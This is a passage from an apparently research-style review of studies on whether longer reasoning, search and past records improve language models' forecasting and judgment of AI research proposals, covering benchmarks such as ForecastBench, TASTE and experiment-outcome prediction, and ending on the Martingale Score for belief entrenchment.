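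*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) separated thinking from searching more directly. Models answered resolved questions as of a simulated date, halfway between the question's opening and its resolution. In one condition the model answered from memory, and in another it first worked out a causal graph, a diagram of which events lead to which. Two further conditions added a search of articles available at that date to each of these. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in these four of the study's six conditions, excluding questions that opened before a model's training data ended.

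| Model | Memory only | Causal graph | Search | Search and graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7 | 64.8 | 72.2 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7 | 59.3 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.9 | 57.4 | 73.5 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.4 | 57.4 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.4 | 46.6 | 59.3 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 67.3 | 58.2 |
| Weighted average | 58.7 | 56.6 | 68.8 | 64.4 |

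Searching helped all six models, by 10 points on average. The causal graph made no clear difference without search, and with search it lowered accuracy for all six. This shows that a model can do more analysis of a kind that sounds useful without forecasting any better. It doesn't establish what a higher effort setting would do, because a prescribed causal graph differs from a longer chain of free reasoning.

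*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models news articles improved their forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours and the most recent events.

### Length or method?

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, varied the effort setting of GPT-5.4 in two kinds of forecasting agent. The ordinary agent alternates between searching and thinking, then states a probability. The structured agent must first choose a quantitative model that suits the question, such as a standard formula for how far a share price is likely to move in two weeks. It then searches for the numbers the formula needs and calculates a base probability. Finally, it looks for relevant facts the formula leaves out and decides how much each should multiply the odds.

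Suppose the formula gives a 20% chance that a share will end the month above some price. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the agent judges that a strong earnings report doubles the odds, they become 0.5, or a probability of 33%. Multiplying the odds for each of several facts is correct only if the facts are independent of one another given the outcome, so the agent has to merge or discard facts that overlap.

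On 90 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, the ordinary agent forecast much less accurately at low effort than at medium or high. The structured agent's accuracy varied much less with effort and was higher at all three levels. It also ran far fewer searches at medium and high effort. On a slightly larger set, an open-source research agent built on the same GPT-5.4 searched more, cost more and forecast less accurately.

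Long reasoning may therefore help an ordinary agent partly by giving it a decent procedure, which a developer could supply directly. This carries over only partly to other kinds of question, because many of the questions concerned share and cryptocurrency prices, and the agent used the same family of formulas for more than 90% of those about share-price ranges. No such formula exists for predicting whether a lie detector will work on sentences outside its training data. The foundation could still ask first for a base rate, such as how often projects of this size publish within two years, and only then for reasons to adjust it up or down.

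### Picking shares with the reading held fixed

An experiment on share prices gives the cleanest separation of thinking from searching. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had models rank the same 100 American shares on 241 trading days in 2024. The models couldn't search, and they received the same inputs at every effort setting: numerical data on past prices and trading, news articles, or the same articles with names and dates removed. Chen and Wang then applied a fixed rule of buying the ten top-ranked shares, betting against the ten lowest and holding these positions for five days, and subtracted trading costs.

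Chen and Wang tested DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows how much the return changed when they raised effort from the lowest available setting to low. Changes are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per day, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Numerical data | News | News without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
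| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

All nine intervals include zero, so Chen and Wang found no reliable gain, but their comparisons were unlikely to detect one of a plausible size. By their calculation, even the most precise comparison needed a true gain of 6.2 basis points a day to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Over a year of trading, that adds up to more than 15 percentage points of extra return. Luck dominates share prices over a few days, much as the term p(1 − p) dominates the Brier score of a single forecast.

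One result did have an interval that excluded zero. In three runs on 48 of the dates, Chen and Wang found that DeepSeek, given the anonymised news, earned 9.0 basis points a day less with low effort than with no reasoning (1.8 to 16.2). Low effort did worse in all three runs, but they traded the same shares on the same days, so their agreement is weak evidence about other days. The first run was the full-year run restricted to those dates, and over the full year low effort did slightly better than no reasoning, by 1.4 basis points a day. It seems more likely that the 48 dates were unlucky for the shares DeepSeek preferred after reasoning than that a little reasoning generally harms its judgment.

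The study also tested GPT and Gemini at no more than low effort. GPT used about 371,000 reasoning tokens in total, or roughly 90 for each low-effort request to rank 25 shares. That is fewer than four tokens per share, which is barely any reasoning. DeepSeek's results are more informative because it used an average of about 22,000 tokens per request across its low, high and maximum settings. In the repeated test, its returns were lower at maximum effort than with no reasoning on all three kinds of input, though each of these differences could be due to chance.

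An economist would object to the choice of task, because thousands of investors read the same news with money at stake and prices have usually moved before a model can act. Here the articles appeared before nine in the morning and the rule traded at the opening price. Once the price reflects most of the public information, later movements are close to unpredictable, and careful reading has no advantage over quick reading. The results fit this view, since 13 of the 18 portfolios lost money after costs. The quick answers showed no skill on this task, so it is a poor test of whether longer reasoning amplifies skill.

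Some markets are easier to beat. On the main set of Polymarket questions in the study by Cao and colleagues, the structured agent had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.149 for the market price at the time of the forecast. Answering the foundation's questions is even less like predicting stock prices. Hardly anyone has considered whether these two researchers can finish twenty experiments, so careful reading could still reveal something new.

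### Estimating quantities

Luck has almost no effect when a model estimates a number that someone has already measured. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for 400 such numbers, including the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes and the share of Germans with an extremely high conscientiousness score. The researchers computed the correct values from raw data so that models would have to estimate most of them instead of recalling published numbers. For each number, the models gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

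Raising effort from low to high did not consistently improve accuracy across nine reasoning models, but the results differed by developer. All three OpenAI models improved. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, and the two smaller models improved by 11 to 13 percentage points between low and high. Claude Opus 4.5's median error stayed at about 23% at every effort level. It may have had less to gain because its low-effort estimates were already much better. DeepSeek's model seemed to get worse with effort, but at the low setting it ran out of tokens on 89% of the questions, and the ones it answered were probably easier.

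The stated ranges were far too narrow at every level of effort, containing the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. With more effort the models widened their ranges somewhat, but not enough to reliably change how often the ranges contained the truth. A mechanical correction by Hobor and colleagues worked much better. They used some of the questions to measure how far the truth lay from each estimate, relative to the width of the stated range, and stretched the ranges for the other questions accordingly. In most cases, the stretched ranges then contained the truth close to 95% of the time. This correction requires only a modest number of known answers and takes almost no computation compared with longer reasoning, but it can't improve the estimates.

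On a smaller set of the questions, web search made the estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled. Searching seems to help most when the answer depends on events too recent to be in the model's training data, which is usual in forecasting but less common in judging a proposal.

### When growth suddenly stops

Most forecasting tests use questions about whether something will happen. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) instead tested forecasts of how large something would become, and found a class of forecasts on which stronger models do worse. The models saw a series of numbers that was growing faster and faster, such as cases in an epidemic or prices in a housing bubble, and gave a range of possible future values. One test used weekly measles cases from American states before the vaccine existed. More capable models were more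 accurate two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate twenty weeks ahead (−0.41), when most outbreaks had peaked and declined.

The error was mostly at the upper end of the range. Stronger models recognised the accelerating growth and raised their high-end figures to follow it, which led to large errors when the growth stopped. This did not happen with series that grew linearly and then dropped. Yes-or-no questions can hide the problem entirely. On forecasts taken from a strategy game, stronger models were better at predicting whether a quantity would pass a given threshold but worse at predicting how large it would be.

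Knowing that growth can stop didn't reliably improve forecasts. Given figures from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then decided to follow the trend. Its central forecast was about seven million times too high. It had correctly considered a reform but given the possibility almost no weight, and listing more considerations wouldn't fix that.

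This is mainly a comparison between models and is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning effort. In most of the experiments, Merrill and colleagues kept reasoning at its minimum. On the strategy game, the correlation was −0.56 among models that reasoned by default, compared with −0.42 for all 28 models. These results give no sign that reasoning removes the problem, but they can't establish that it makes the problem worse, because the two groups contain different models and the estimates are imprecise.

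A forecaster could decide case by case whether to reason at all. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, compared reasoning with simpler methods, such as finding similar past cases or adopting the market's price, on questions in the style of ForecastBench. The best method depended on the question's source, with past cases best for some kinds of data and market prices or cautious default forecasts better for others. Wang then wrote a rule that picks a method based on features such as how much history is available and how far off the outcome is. The rule, refitted as questions resolved, had the best average score among Wang's non-LLM systems, by a modest margin. For the foundation, this would mean forecasting publication from the track record of similar projects and saving deliberation for questions without a track record, such as whether the single list of sentences invalidates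 the lie detector's test.

### Have AI forecasters caught up with people?

The forecasting systems that companies run use far more computation than a model giving a single answer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes them as ordinary leading models inside a program that takes them through a long research process, which makes them slower and more expensive to use. Their results come from forecasts on real questions with known outcomes, and by the summer of 2026 those results were very good.

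In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published a report titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The benchmark includes "dataset" questions, which are about series such as share prices or economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from betting and forecasting sites. A system from Cassi AI ranked first overall and was the first AI system to score above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

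Cassi's system first breaks a question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It retrieves current information and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. The system therefore combines long deliberation with search, parallel sampling and a form of checking.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim, because a small or noisy sample can fail to distinguish forecasters who really differ. The institute itself says the results fit parity better than superiority. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* goes further, and its objections deserve attention even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. The human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts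 little. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and earlier research found that teams beat individuals. The institute compares the 2024 forecasts with those of systems that answered different questions two years later, using a statistical adjustment that it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also reports that an AI system matched the market but did not beat it in a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, and that, according to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers.

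Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who simply submitted the displayed price would score about 71 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 when they saw it. Seeing the price thus raised their score by more than 16 points, but copying it would have raised their score further. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

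This weakens the claim that AI systems have independent judgment on market questions, but the same doubt applies to the superforecasters, who also saw the prices and, in some cases, referred to them in their explanations. Their lead over the market is based on only 57 resolved questions. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it, since two good forecasters with the same information should often agree.

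The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old human baseline. It had apparently published no results by early December.

The forecasting site Metaculus already runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions as its professional forecasters in the same season. A score of zero means that the ten best bots, as a team, do as well as ten professionals. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 questions in spring 2026 and reports a score of −1.25, with an interval of −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports −0.26 for the summer. The professionals' lead in both 2026 seasons could be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

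Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. On 20 August, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten positions, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Rough parity on ordinary forecasting questions now seems well supported because several comparisons point to it, though ForecastBench alone would not have established it.

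The foundation wants to know what will happen if it funds the replication team, and whether the money will make the difference. In November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters on these questions. Progress in AI research is also hard to forecast, for people as well as AI systems. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Both the lie detector and the replication study depend on where AI research is heading, so a forecaster with an excellent record on elections could still misjudge them.

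### Why a good record can't show what thinking contributed

Nobody enters the same system in these tournaments twice, once with long reasoning and once without. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed almost the whole gap to the professionals. Over those months, developers switched to newer models and improved the bots' searching, prompts and methods of combining forecasts. More reasoning may therefore have contributed a great deal or hardly anything. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, based on 39 developers in the autumn 2025 tournament, concludes that with leading models available to everyone, the design of the surrounding program makes much more difference. That design determines both how long the system reasons and what it reads.

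Combining forecasts also makes results harder to interpret. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse. A system that runs several strong models and then has another weigh their arguments might succeed because of the choice of models, the cancelling of random errors, or the final deliberation, and its score doesn't distinguish between them.

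An experimenter could separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of searching by swapping the articles that agents read. One agent would forecast at low effort and another at high effort, both searching freely, and the experimenter would save every article each one opened. The low-effort model would then forecast using only the articles the high-effort agent found. If the original Brier scores were 0.20 at low effort and 0.16 at high effort, and the low-effort model scored 0.17 with the better articles, three quarters of the improvement would have come from the reading. Giving the high-effort model only the low-effort agent's articles would show whether long reasoning can make up for poor material. Reasoning also guides what an agent searches for, and the first swap would credit that benefit to the articles. That is the right way to count for the foundation's purpose, because a model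 that judges two finished proposals has all its reading from the start.

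## Judging AI research: expert preferences and experimental results

To choose between its two proposals, the foundation needs research judgment, the ability to tell which project is worth doing before anyone does it. Experimenters have tested this ability in models by comparing their judgments with the preferences of experienced researchers and with the results of experiments that were later run.

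### An answer key made of opinions

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task very close to the foundation's. They started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks keep failing against new attacks. For each of 45 questions, Opus 4.6 then wrote dozens of new proposals. Several rounds of automatic filtering and editing reduced these to three short proposals per question, or 135 in all.

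Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong.

Before discussing a set with each other, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. It was 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion, and 49% for all preferences after discussion. The 68% rests on only 58 comparisons, so its standard error is about 6 points.

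Claude Fable 5 used transcripts of the discussions to sort 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A second, more careful reading could resolve many of these, and a model that reasons for longer might avoid them too. Rereading is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, or the 21% that came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility.

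Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts in the answer key.

To estimate how well people would do on the benchmark, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a researcher outside the original discussion. The higher score went to the proposal in the key 77% of the time, though this estimate varies between 70% and 82% depending on which pairs the ten-pair limit removes. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

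Even a perfect judge would probably score well below 100%, because the key contains errors. Suppose every pair has a truly better proposal, and the person who set the key and the person who checks it are each right with probability p, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77,

which gives a p of about 0.87. A perfect judge would then agree with the key 87% of the time.

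The filters also removed the hard cases. If the foundation has already discarded the weak applications, its last two proposals are probably closer in quality than the pairs in the benchmark. Choosing between them may well be like the comparisons on which the researchers agreed about half the time.

### One model improved with more effort

Nineteen models took the test at their highest available effort. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without the questions that had prompted the proposals. Baig and colleagues then averaged the model's probabilities to get one verdict per pair. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

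Raising effort from low to max took Fable 5 from 48% to 60%. In a harder format, where the model scored each proposal without seeing the other and the experimenters compared the two scores, Fable 5 rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

This result is much less certain than it looks. A score on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5/92)), and a rise of 12 points amounts to 11 pairs. Because the model judged the same pairs both times, the strength of the evidence depends on how many verdicts changed. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a rise at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if 23 verdicts changed (17 for the better and 6 for the worse), and about 6% of the time if 41 changed (26 for the better and 15 for the worse).

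Baig and colleagues varied the effort of 16 models. Even if effort made no difference to any of them, the chance that at least one would improve this much is about 24% in the first case and 62% in the second. These figures assume the models are independent, which is only roughly true. The improvement in the second format makes luck a less likely explanation, but a new set of pairs would be stronger evidence, since both formats use the same proposals and answer key. Fable 5 also improved clearly on the 52 pairs that exclude the four most common proposals. It probably benefited from thinking longer, though the true gain could be much smaller than 12 points. Measuring a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 2.5 would require about 400 pairs if a quarter of the verdicts change.

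The ranking of the models is no more certain. If all 19 had guessed independently, their scores would average about 50% with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the best would reach 60% about half the time. The actual scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. But models often make the same mistakes, which would keep guessed scores closer together, so some of the differences between models may still be real.

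The wording of the task also mattered. The standard prompt told the model to ignore its own taste and predict the score a particular researcher had given. When asked for its own judgment instead, Opus 5 went from 51% to 62%, a gain almost as large as the one Fable 5 got from extra effort. Extra effort also generally helped less with this wording. Part of Fable 5's gain may therefore come from getting better at predicting another person's opinion, which the foundation doesn't need.

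Newer models did not clearly outscore older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Both models scored near chance at judging proposals, so there is no evidence here that their ability on those tests carries over.

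### Where the verdicts went wrong

Some models were very sensitive to the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed Qwen3.7-Max's probability by 25 points on average. Much of this was randomness, because repeating the question in the same order changed it by 16 points. Fable 5's probability changed by about 4 points in both cases. Across the 19 models, those more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though each score averages the two orders.

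The researchers and the models received the same instructions, which said that every proposal adequately answered the question that had prompted it and that they should judge the idea itself. The models often ignored this. When both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different questions.

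Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions when it could see the questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on the same-question pairs to 47%, and raised the average of five leading models on those pairs by 17 points. With 18 pairs the standard error is about 12 points, so the exact figures mean little. But the justifications, which the models wrote while running at maximum effort, support the same conclusion. Long deliberation did not stop the models from judging by a prominent criterion they had been told to ignore. A foundation that requested proposals on a particular problem might want its judge to use that criterion, but it would still need a judge that follows instructions.

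The models also gave too little weight to novelty, which they could recognise. In a separate test, five models compared the proposals in each pair for importance, feasibility and novelty. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings did predict the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no relation to the models' preferences. A model could therefore have agreed with the researchers more often by weighting its existing judgments differently.

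Replicating twenty published experiments is not novel. If the foundation trained its judge to match researchers who strongly favor novelty, the judge would probably choose the lie detector more often, and its benchmark score would rise. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether those researchers are right about novelty.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Readers have objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. For every 15 proposals, each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal. In the main comparison of effort settings, the models averaged roughly 500 to 5,000 tokens per answer, and they had no web search. A grant reviewer might check whether somebody has already done the work, which could easily change the verdict.

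The comparison between 77% and 60% also gave the researchers an advantage, because they had discussed the proposals while each model judged alone. Letting models debate might close some of the gap. The evidence from Fermi questions is discouraging, though, because copies of a model that read one another's estimates came to agree without removing their shared error.

Short reviews provide little information, even when professionals do them. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection meeting without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed a model had written them. Baig and colleagues see this partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly as a limitation of quick human review.

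A benchmark that gave experts more time to judge would be especially useful for testing whether longer reasoning improves AI judgment. If the answer key records what researchers think after ten minutes, a model that reasons for much longer and finds a real flaw may lose marks for it.

### Counting citations, or running the experiment

Citations would be easier to collect, since anyone can count them for thousands of papers. Baig and colleagues mention *TastyBench* (2025) and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) among projects that measure research taste by how many citations papers receive or how quickly they receive them. Citations record the attention of a whole field, so they depend less on the quirks of ten reviewers. But they also depend on the authors' fame and on which topics are fashionable, so a model that predicts them well may have learned mostly what is popular. A paper can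 also be cited by people who are refuting it, and a proposal that never received funding has no citations.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used experimental results instead in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They extracted pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. The better method was whichever won on more of the paper's benchmarks. A model read descriptions of both methods, with the results removed, and predicted the winner. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

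GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with a search system that found and summarised earlier papers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about the same or slightly higher. The models are old and differ in ways other than reasoning length, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of longer reasoning.

The models may have had some skill that their inconsistent answers hid, although Wen and colleagues describe these results as no better than guessing. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted the prediction as wrong if the answers conflicted. Under this strict rule, a model that guessed at random each time it was asked would score 25%. A score of 52% could come from a model that gives consistent answers on three quarters of the pairs and is right on 69% of those.

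Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score to 77.0%. Training it instead on examples of its own written reasoning that had led to correct predictions left its score at about 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model with almost no skill at the task reaches many of its correct predictions through bad arguments, which make poor training material.

GPT-4.1's score also depended on what it read. On a sample of 600 pairs, it scored 42.0% without search, 38.8% with only the abstracts of related papers, and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers, which include details of what worked and what didn't.

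Human experts did badly too. On 45 pairs from natural language processing, a majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system. The difference is only seven pairs, so it is weaker evidence of superhuman judgment than the percentages make it seem. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair, and individually they agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. That is little more than the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins, since each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

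The 77% may also overstate how well the system would judge new proposals. Authors usually publish a comparison when their own method wins, so a model could do well by recognising which method is the authors' own. Wen and colleagues checked hundreds of possible shortcuts, including length, recency and mathematical complexity, and found the system fairly robust, though they don't rule shortcuts out. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent about 100 hours each implementing, the system was right 63.6% of the time. With so few pairs, the standard error is above 8 points.

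### Past results against longer reasoning

The most direct comparison of thinking with knowledge comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments in nine settings, which used almost 172,000 hours of computation on H100 chips. Each experiment tested a change to a standard recipe for training or running a model, such as a new learning-rate schedule, and measured the improvement. A language model then predicted the improvement from a description of a change it had not seen.

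The main measure is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the experiments with the actual order. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the exact reverse. If there are n experiments without ties, and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and actual rank, the correlation is

1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Suppose a model ranks five experiments and swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four ranks are off by 1 and the other is correct, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

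Wang and colleagues tested five effort levels on one of the nine settings, a small language model called OLMo3-100M. Going from low to max effort raised the correlation between Claude Opus 5's predicted improvements and the actual ones from 0.609 to 0.648. At low effort, adding records of 320 past experiments raised it to 0.892. If predicted and actual improvements follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, Claude Opus 5 orders a random pair of experiments correctly about 72%, 73% and 86% of the time, respectively.

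The 0.039 gain from effort could easily be due to chance. The test contained 160 experiments, and the intervals that Wang and colleagues report for similar comparisons suggest that a difference of this size is about one standard error. The gain from the records is far too large to be due to chance. Effort also seems to have mattered little when the records were in the prompt, since the correlation at high effort was about 0.90.

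Changing the model didn't make up for missing records either. All thirteen models scored higher with the records (0.638 to 0.896) than any of them did without them (−0.362 to 0.621).

The table gives the rank correlations for the five settings for which Wang and colleagues supplied records from that setting. The language-model figures are all for Opus 5 at high effort. The column for similar experiments gives the results of a simple statistical method that finds the most similar past changes and uses their median improvement as its prediction.

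| Setting | Past records | Opus 5, no records | Similar experiments | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Programming training | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Faster inference | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

On OLMo3-100M, the simple method reached 0.78 with no reasoning, compared with 0.648 for Opus 5 at max effort without records. The simple method used hundreds of measurements that Opus 5 had not seen and could not recover by reasoning longer.

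Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model picked three of sixteen candidate experiments, the records reduced the gap between its best pick and the best candidate by an average of 58% across the five settings. Scoring sixteen candidates cost about $6, while running one typical experiment cost about $127.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

Wang and colleagues conclude that, in the settings they tested, missing knowledge limits prediction more than limited reasoning does. This seems right for OLMo3-100M, but that was the only setting in which they varied reasoning effort, and they did so with only one model. The outcome in that setting was also a number that a computer could measure after about 18 hours on one chip.

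The records were also unusually relevant, because they came from the small model that the test was about. Records from other systems helped less. In a test on five small models, giving Opus 5 records from the other four raised its average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The simple method averaged 0.36 with the same records, well below the 0.63 that Opus 5 averaged without any.

For example, several systems had improved when they switched to versions of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), so the simple method predicted that a Muon variant would also help a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

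Evidence from a different system or project has to be interpreted, and longer reasoning could plausibly help with that. The effort comparison didn't test this because it used only records from the same system. The foundation would have to interpret such evidence, because any past projects it could consult would differ from both proposals in many ways.

The results from Wen and colleagues fit the conclusion about knowledge, since full papers and thousands of known outcomes both helped GPT-4.1. The evidence from TASTE is more mixed. Baig and colleagues gave models the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals. Compared with using neither examples nor marking instructions, this raised Kimi K3 from 58% to 65% but lowered Opus 5 from 46% to 35%. The models often drew crude lessons from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Marking instructions alone raised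 Fable 5 from 46% to 60%, as large a difference as across the whole range of effort settings. Past opinions seem much less useful to a judge than past measurements, though differences this size on 92 pairs are again uncertain.

If missing evidence is the main problem, models should do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

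Opus 5.5 therefore did better than experts at choosing experiments, while closely related models did only slightly better than chance at comparing written proposals. The two measures differ too much for a direct comparison, and TASTE's low scores may partly reflect an unreliable answer key. Still, in TasteVal, as in Go, real results reveal bad ideas, but a model has no such results to learn from when it deliberates over two finished proposals.

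This makes the history of similar projects more valuable to the foundation than a higher effort setting, at least for the parts of its decision with measurable outcomes. The foundation will never have 320 closely matched records, but 34 were enough to raise the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62 in the programming setting of Wang and colleagues' study. The judge might learn from records of a few dozen earlier lie detectors, including unpublished failures, how often such classifiers work on sentences outside their training data. But it would have to learn from the proposal itself that these engineers plan to draw their training and test sentences from a single list, and neither yardstick in this section tests whether longer reasoning would find that.

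## What happens to beliefs and confidence during a long chain of reasoning

Suppose the foundation's model writes early on that the probe proposal looks stronger, and 4,000 words later it recommends the probe. In between, it may have looked for reasons to revise its early view and found none, or it may have collected support for that view. The recommendation is the same either way, so researchers track how a model's beliefs and confidence change while it reasons to tell the two apart.

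### The Martingale Score

Belief entrenchment is the tendency of reasoning to push a verdict further in the direction it already leaned. He et al. measure it with the Martingale Score, named after the martingale property. Under this property, a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change of mind. If a model that starts at a probability of 0.7 usually ends up higher, and one that starts at 0.3 usually ends up lower, anyone who knows the starting belief can predict the direction of the change.

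To calculate the score, the experimenters split a chain of reasoning into steps. A second model, GPT-4o, reads the steps and states a probability for "yes" after each one. The experimenters then fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief, Δb, from the earlier belief b:

Δb = β₀ + β₁·b + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, M. With b̄ for the average earlier belief and Δb̄ for the average change,

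M = Σ(Δb − Δb̄)(b − b̄) / Σ(b − b̄)².

A rational reasoner scores zero on average. A positive score means beliefs become more extreme, and a negative score means they move back towards the middle.

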